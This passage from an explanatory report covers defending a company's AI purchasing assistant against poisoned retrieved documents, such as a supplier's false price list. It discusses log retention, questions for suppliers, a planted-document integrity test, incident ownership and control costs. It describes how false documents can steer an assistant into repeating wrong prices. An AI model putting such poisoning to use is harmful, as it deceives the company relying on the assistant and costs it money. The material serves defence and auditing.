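AI suppliers had a similar dispute in 2026, though it was about people misusing models. From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required the company to keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic explains that sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it isn't enough. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept.

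OpenAI took a different approach in August, when it previewed automated checks that would run across several exchanges without its staff being able to read them (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The content would stay on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer held. Anthropic then announced a similar compromise. By 23 November, its business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, 2026).

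Both companies therefore offered customers control of the records. Customer control also suits investigations of poisoned documents, because an AI supplier cannot know that a part should cost €12.40. But the customer then has to keep the evidence and know how to use it, as companies that run their models in-house have always had to.

How long logs are kept also matters. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* warns that the default 30-day retention is too short for most security investigations. Breaches in IBM's study went unnoticed for about six months on average, and the false price in the invented example above lasted ten months.

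A company can ease the conflict by keeping different records for different periods. The manufacturer might delete buyers' names and the text of their questions after 30 days. It could keep a shorter record of each answer for two years, with only the time, the part number, the price given, and the identifiers and checksums of the passages used. That would be enough to trace €14.20 to the upload if the manufacturer also kept a copy of the file, because the contents of a deleted document can't be recovered from its checksum alone.

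AWS recommends restricting access to such logs and masking sensitive fields. But masking has to be selective, because investigators can't trace a false price in a log that hides prices. Some records still can't be kept. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that some systems can't lawfully or safely keep complete traces, and says designers should make each loss explicit. The company would then at least know in advance which incidents it couldn't investigate.

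Encryption can prevent software from checking a document. For example, a scanner can't compare the prices in a password-protected file with the contract. The company could refuse such files, or open them in an isolated system before accepting them. Ordinary encryption of stored files isn't a problem as long as the checking software can decrypt them. That software can run inside the company's own systems, so no outsider has to see the prices.

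### Different questions for suppliers

A company using a threat model that includes integrity would keep its existing questions about leaks and add others. The first column below lists typical questions about leaks, and the second lists the question to ask alongside each.

| Usual question | Question to add |
|---|---|
| Who can see our data? | Who can add to or change each collection the system reads, and who can write to its index? |
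| Do you encrypt our data? | Can you show that a passage hasn't changed since we approved it? |
| Where did the training data come from? | How would you detect tampering with the training data or the weights? |
| How accurate is the system? | How often does it repeat a false statement when one of our documents contains it? |
| How long do you keep our data? | If we question an answer six months later, what records will exist, and who will hold them? |
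| Can you delete our data? | Does deletion reach passages, caches, summaries and notes, and how do you test that? |
| What happens if the service fails? | If retrieval or a security check fails, does the system stop or answer without it? |

Some published questions are a good starting point but need widening. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* asks whether an organization can "detect, remove, and remediate malicious or accidental changes" in the data it uses to train, tune or evaluate models. It doesn't ask the same about documents that a model retrieves, which carry most of the risk for the purchasing assistant. P-SSCRM's *Confirm Integrity of AI model data*, part of a framework for software supply chains, asks how a company tracks the provenance of its models and data. Both sets of questions are for the organization itself, and the manufacturer should also ask its own purchasing department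 the first question in the table.

### A different test for in-house hosting

Organizations usually judge in-house hosting by whether data stays inside the company. OWASP calls running an open-weight model on a company's own premises the "most secure" option. But the questions it suggests for outside hosting mainly concern confidentiality: where the model runs, what the supplier keeps and logs, and whether the supplier trains on customers' data.

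A test for integrity would use a harmless false document. Staff would register an invented supplier, upload a price list for an invented part whose contract gives a different price, and measure four things:

- whether the assistant repeats the false price
- whether it can get that price onto a draft order
- how long it takes anyone to notice
- whether the price is still in the assistant's notes after staff delete the file

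They would run the test on both the in-house and the hosted version. If the results were the same, in-house hosting would still be worth having for privacy, but the company couldn't count it as a defence against false documents.

### Incidents and owners

Very few security teams have a written plan for discovering that someone has been exploiting an AI assistant for weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. A plan needs a definition of what should trigger it. The manufacturer could use this one:

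> An integrity incident is any unauthorized or deceptive change to something the assistant reads or runs on, or any answer or action that relied on such a change, whether or not data left the company.

The word "deceptive" covers cases such as a supplier who has permission to upload a price list but uploads a false one. Staff should treat any serious error as a possible incident until they have traced its source. The Isle of Man's cybersecurity centre, CSC, advises organizations to rehearse such incidents and to restore data from a known good state.

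OWASP recommends assigning an owner to each component. At the manufacturer, the legal department could own the contracts, purchasing the supplier files, and IT the index and weights. One named person should also be responsible for the whole assistant and have the authority to switch it off. The head of purchasing would be a sensible choice, because that department loses money when a price is wrong.

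### Are the controls worth it?

OWASP warns that many controls are expensive and can interfere with a system's normal work. The ranking helps identify where not to spend money. If the manufacturer receives 200 certificates a year and an employee paid €40 an hour spends 15 minutes confirming each, the check costs €2,000 a year, compared with the invented expected loss of €24,000 from false certificates. Checking web pages as carefully would make little sense because their expected loss was only €1,250.

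False alarms could make the system fail more easily than its cost could. Suppose suppliers make 480 honest price changes a year and two dishonest ones. An employee who had to approve every change would see 240 honest ones for each dishonest one and would soon stop reading them. If software first cleared the 450 honest changes that matched a signed amendment, the employee would see only 32, and one in 16 would be dishonest. An employee could manage that many, but the number would stay that low only if the legal department filed amendments promptly.

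Holding documents for approval also makes the assistant less up to date. A delayed price update costs little. If a supplier cuts a price by €0.50 and approval takes two days, the company overpays by about €33 on the 67 parts it buys in that time. But a two-day delay to a safety warning could be dangerous, so the assistant should show the warning immediately, clearly marked as unconfirmed, and should not automatically cancel an order because of it.

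No combination of these controls stops every attack. *Trident* acknowledges that if a user tells an agent to do whatever an email asks, no policy can always distinguish the user's wishes from an attacker's. Trust labels also fail if someone uses a stolen legal department account to alter a contract at level 3. But a defence can still be valuable if it shortens attacks, because much of the loss depends on how long they last. At 1,000 parts a month, a false price that goes unnoticed for ten months costs €18,000, while one that a test question exposes after ten days costs €600.
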